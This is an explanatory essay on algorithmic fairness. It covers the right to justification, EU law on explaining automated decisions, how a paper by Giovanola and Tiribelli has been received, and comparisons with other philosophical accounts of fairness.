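European lawmakers have accepted part of the case for using sensitive data. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, which include race and health, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The permission doesn't cover compensatory tools, so an insurer that wanted a customer's health data to offer extra support would need another legal ground, such as explicit consent. The "explicitly" clause fits the law fairly well here.

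### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The right to justification can mean a right to know how a system reached a decision or a right to know why the decision is correct. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that only the second matters. They distinguish transparency, which is openness about an algorithm's inner workings, from justifiability, which is the algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct.

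In their main example, a man with late-stage cancer comes from a culture in which shared meals matter a great deal. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would ruin his enjoyment of food. An algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences. If his doctor tells him only that ethnicity affected the result, he may reject good advice. He needs to hear that chemotherapy would take away something he lives for. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* likewise argues that any recommendation must fit the patient's values and that the patient must be able to understand why it does.

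Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a second program that supplies such reasons after the first has made its recommendation. The reasons need not match how the first program worked. They acknowledge that this could be dangerous. In their example, a bank rejects a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, giving as its reason that the score is below 720, but rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Each decision has a reasonable-sounding justification, but together the justifications conceal discrimination. Muralidharan and Savulescu propose regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent with one another.

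Giovanola and Tiribelli agree that full transparency is unnecessary, but they want people to know about inputs and process as well as results. Their position in this disagreement is the stronger one. An audit might expose the bank eventually, but the applicant can't conduct one, and he has only the letter that mentions 720. If the letter gives a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, he can do little to contest it. *Justifiability and AI* usefully separates motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. The loan applicant needs both kinds, while the cancer patient mostly needs a normative reason.

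### What European law provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions by companies that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where it permits such decisions under a contract or with consent, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. These protections may not help the smoker if a human underwriter sets her premium on a model's advice. Cotogni (2024) notes in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* that there has been much debate about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this debate in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually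 applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists health insurance pricing as a high-risk use, so Article 86 could apply to a European smoker.

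It isn't certain when she can start using this right. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026 left that date in place. The amended *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to that date, but it postpones the rules for classifying systems like the insurer's as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk and that the right therefore doesn't apply.

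Even when Article 86 applies, it provides less than Giovanola and Tiribelli want. A smoker who learns that smoking raised her premium has an explanation, but she has a justification only if the insurer can defend charging her for it. *"Just" Algorithms* (2021) proposes a justification statement under the GDPR, in which the organisation responsible for the data shows why its system is not unfair or discriminatory. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise want the AI Act to require justifiability instead of transparency.

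A better-worded right would still be of little use to someone who can't exercise it. Ljungholm (2026) argues that the people most at risk find the protections in both laws difficult to invoke and even harder to enforce. Ethnic minorities, migrants, disabled people and the poor are overrepresented among those subject to algorithmic decisions, and Ljungholm thinks that protecting them requires redesigning institutions as well as changing the law. The help with contesting decisions that the companion paper calls for would be a start, since a smoker who can't afford her premium probably can't afford a lawyer.

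## How has the paper been received, and how does it compare with other accounts?

*Weapons of moral construction?* has received about a fifth as many citations as its companion paper on healthcare. In April 2026, the citation database Crossref listed 26 works that cite it and 139 that cite the companion paper. Other databases cover different journals and give different totals. In December 2025, the University of Macerata's page for *Weapons of moral construction?* showed 30 citations in Scopus and 23 in Web of Science.

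The size of the healthcare field probably explains part of the gap. Access may have mattered too, because the publisher charged people to read the paper for almost two years. On 17 January 2024, the journal published Giovanola and Tiribelli's *Correction to* (2024), which made the paper open access. Despite its title, the notice corrects no errors in the paper.

### What citing authors do with it

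Citation counts don't show how many people adopt a definition and how many only mention it in passing. Here they are also easy to misread, because "Giovanola and Tiribelli 2022" can mean either this paper or its companion, which came out online in 2022 and in a journal volume in 2023.

Bagattini and Shao (2025), in *Prejudiced Futures?*, are a case in point. They write about time-series forecasting, which uses a sequence of past values to predict future ones, such as next winter's electricity demand. They cite Giovanola and Tiribelli for the view that fairness is more than non-discrimination or statistical parity, and that it has a relational side as well as a distributive one. Both papers contain that view, but Bagattini and Shao list only the companion paper in their references (with the wrong identifier). They also cite it on the use of past medical spending as a proxy for need, which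 is the companion paper's example. So they are evidence of the companion paper's influence, and they shouldn't count as adopting the three components in *Weapons of moral construction?*

Giovanola and Tiribelli go beyond their evidence when they write that algorithms for allocating ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic often relied on past spending. The main study they cite for this appeared in 2019, before the pandemic began.

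Otherwise Bagattini and Shao use the account approvingly, adopting its two dimensions of fairness and its idea of respect for particular individuals, but not its more specific principles. They conclude from this idea of respect that people should be able to understand, contest and influence decisions about them. They also want developers to test forecasts with several metrics at once and to ask the people affected what fair treatment would mean.

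Their own contribution is to ask whether a system stays fair. Suppose a poor household uses little electricity because it can't afford to heat its home. A forecaster may take this as a sign of low need, and the grid operator may then plan too little capacity for the area, which makes the shortage worse. An audit at launch could miss this. This question is a useful addition because Giovanola and Tiribelli's criteria mostly concern how a system treats someone when it makes a decision.

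Giovanola also cites the paper in *Introduction* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola 2023), which opens a journal collection on digital technologies and human decision-making. *Introduction* mentions the paper once, for the claim that algorithms can restrict the range of people's choices, and doesn't discuss its definition of fairness. Self-citation is normal, but it isn't evidence that other philosophers accept the argument.

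There seems to be no published critique of the paper, although an objection inside a longer article would be easy to miss. The paper has so few citations that the lack of critiques probably means few people have examined its argument closely. Comparing it with independent work on the same problem is a better test of the argument.

### The same low wage for everyone

Like Giovanola and Tiribelli, Fish and Stark (2022) suspect that fairness metrics overlook how people relate to one another. In *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, they support this suspicion with a mathematical model of a job market.

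A firm that needs a worker offers a wage *w* to a candidate who needs a job. If she accepts, she gains *w* − 1 and the firm gains 2 − *w*, so she breaks even at a wage of 1, and they share the benefit equally at 1.5. If she refuses, both must turn to the rest of the market.

Suppose other employers would pay her 1.5, but she and the firm both think they would pay only 0.5. The firm offers 0.5, and she accepts because she expects nothing better. Since she never looks elsewhere, neither discovers the mistake. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs and nothing that happens proves those beliefs wrong.

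| What both sides believe others would pay her | Firm's offer | Her response | Her gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 | Accepts | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 (right) | 1.5 | Accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 (right) | 0.5 | Refuses and works elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fish and Stark call an outcome "blatantly unfair" to someone if she gains nothing or loses, even though both sides would gain in another equilibrium. The outcome in the top row of the table meets that definition.

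Now suppose the firm offers 0.5 to every candidate, and all of them are equally productive. Every group gets the same offers, so the firm satisfies both statistical parity and equalised odds. It also satisfies individual fairness, since the difference in how it treats any two people is zero, which can't exceed the distance between them. The firm has no ill will towards anyone and isn't using group membership to guess at productivity. Fish and Stark prove that a blatantly unfair outcome can pass all these tests at once.

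They also show that an auditor who looks only at the offers can't detect the problem. The firm offers 0.5 in both the top and bottom rows of the table, but the beliefs in the market around it differ, and in the bottom row the candidate knows her worth and walks away unharmed.

Like the manager with the changing shifts, a firm that underpays everyone equally seems to be unfair without discriminating. Fish and Stark instead treat such equilibria as a distinct form of discrimination, widening the word's meaning much as Kong does. But when every candidate gets the same bad offer, it is hard to say whom the firm is discriminating against.

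Fish and Stark's model does less damage to distributive theories in general than their subtitle's phrase "the failure of distributional equality" suggests. It shows that rules fail if they only compare candidates with one another. A rule based on how much each person ends up with would detect the problem, and Fish and Stark concede that maximising the smallest share would force an even split. They think their approach will differ more from such rules in settings where people don't know or agree on what others need, but they leave those settings to future work.

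Giovanola and Tiribelli's right to justification would matter most in those settings. In the model, each side already knows what the other stands to gain or lose, but a real candidate often doesn't know why an offer is low. If she could ask, and learned that the firm assumed she had no other options, she might apply elsewhere and find that the assumption was false.

### Equal chances for the equally deserving

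In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2023), Loi, Herlitz and Heidari take almost the opposite approach. They propose a principle for determining when a fairness metric is the right one, and they state it precisely enough to test. (Loi also co-wrote the proposal on design publicity.)

Their opening example, adapted from an earlier paper by Robert Long, shows the conflict in the loan example more starkly. An algorithm grades 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, and its grades are equally reliable in both groups, as predictive parity requires. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserve an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who deserve one.

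The principle of fair equality of chances says that equally deserving people should have the same prospects whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

E(*U* | *g*, *j*) = E(*U* | *g*′, *j*),

where E means the average to expect, *U* is the benefit someone receives, *g* and *g*′ are any two groups, and *j* is the strength of a person's claim to the benefit. "Deserving" has a technical sense here. It covers whatever justifies unequal outcomes in a given case, which could be need, effort or responsibility.

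The appropriate fairness metric depends on what the benefit is and what justifies it. Suppose a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. The cash is the benefit, and it is justified because the child would leave without it. The appropriate metric is therefore equalised odds, which requires that children who would leave have the same chance of a payment whatever their race, and that children who would stay do too. The authors admit an awkward side effect. If Black children are more likely to leave school, the white children who receive cash will be less likely to have needed it than the Black children who do.

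Loi and colleagues' case for predictive parity is more contrived. In it, a company lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and advises the riskier drivers not to race. If survival is the benefit, and the company's advice determines how strong a claim each driver has to it, then the drivers it clears to race should be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. This requires the strange view that people who ignore a warning have a much weaker claim to survive, which Loi and colleagues say they chose to illustrate the logic. They accept that the principle may often support neither metric.

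This is still more help with choosing a metric than Giovanola and Tiribelli offer. However, the principle doesn't specify which outcomes are just, and the verdict on the smoker's insurance depends on that. Loi and Joachim Baumann have argued that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group. The insurer passes this test, because poor and better-off smokers pay the same $600 surcharge and cost the same $600 more. But if justice requires everyone to pay the same for health cover, the insurer fails, because nothing justifies a difference in price and the average poor customer pays $180 extra while the average better-off customer pays $60.

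Loi and colleagues need a theory of just outcomes, and Giovanola and Tiribelli have at least part of one. The two accounts could work together, with fair equality of opportunity helping to determine which differences are justified. Someone would still have to decide how much a poor childhood weakens the case for charging a smoker more, because neither account quantifies this.

The principle also doesn't cover some complaints. The firm that offers everyone 0.5 would satisfy it, since all the candidates have the same prospects. Loi and colleagues don't have to call that firm fair, because they present their principle as a necessary condition of fairness and leave room for other conditions, possibly including equal respect.

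A deeper disagreement is about which groups count. Loi and colleagues' principle protects only socially salient groups, such as those defined by race or religion. If an algorithm happened to favour people born on even dates, they would say that the others had suffered an injustice, but that the procedure could still be fair. If fairness requires respect for particular individuals, though, the procedure seems unfair. Someone denied a loan because of her birthday has been treated arbitrarily, and it isn't obvious why she should have to belong to a recognised group to call that unfair.

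### Harm without loss

Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a lender whose algorithm judges loan applicants partly by their keystrokes as they fill in the form. They side with the applicants who are rejected, suggesting that if the aim is equal opportunity or equal standing for all, the lender should be held accountable for this practice even though slow typists are not a protected group.

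Naudts and Vedder's chapter, written for a collection on AI law and ethics, begins with the idea that an unfair procedure is an arbitrary one. Algorithms can pass this test too easily, because they apply rules consistently and can nearly always find some correlation to serve as a reason. A system that automatically fines speeding drivers treats politicians and ordinary citizens alike, but it also fines someone rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. Naudts and Vedder use this example to show that impartiality is not neutral. It also clearly illustrates what respect for particular individuals would add to equal treatment.

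Naudts and Vedder then contrast distributive theories, including Rawls's, with relational ones. Distributive theories treat advantages as things that people possess or lack. Naudts and Vedder draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that rights, power and opportunities are better understood as social processes. For example, two people may have the same right to vote, but if nobody listens to one of them because of prejudice, they don't have an equal say.

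On this view, a system can wrong people regardless of how it affects their share of goods. Airport body scanners built around two genders risk treating trans and non-binary passengers as unrecognisable. In the Netherlands, risk scores for childcare benefits reflected the assumption that ethnic minorities and poor people were more likely to commit fraud. A parent whom officials wrongly suspected might have had a serious complaint even without losing any money.

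Naudts and Vedder describe the forms of relational harm more specifically than Giovanola and Tiribelli's companion paper does, and they consider more of the people involved. They worry that the EU's AI Act leaves companies and standards bodies too much power to decide what fairness means. They also ask whether a system can be fair if its makers removed its biases by paying Kenyan workers very little to label violent and sexual material. Giovanola and Tiribelli concentrate on the people subject to a system's decisions. But Forst's right to justification covers everyone involved in a relationship, so their account could fairly easily extend to those workers.

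Naudts and Vedder say they do not wish to promote a decisive account of fairness, justice or equality, and their chapter is a guide to the options. Giovanola and Tiribelli defend a particular view. They can say that a scanner wrongs a passenger, even if she still catches her flight, by failing to respect her standing as a person, which gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

Both pairs of authors think that fairness needs a distributive side as well as a relational one. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) gives an example that supports this view. Market pressure may lead a company to move production elsewhere and lay off its workers, without anyone thinking less of their work. The workers lose their wages even if they have all the recognition they could want.
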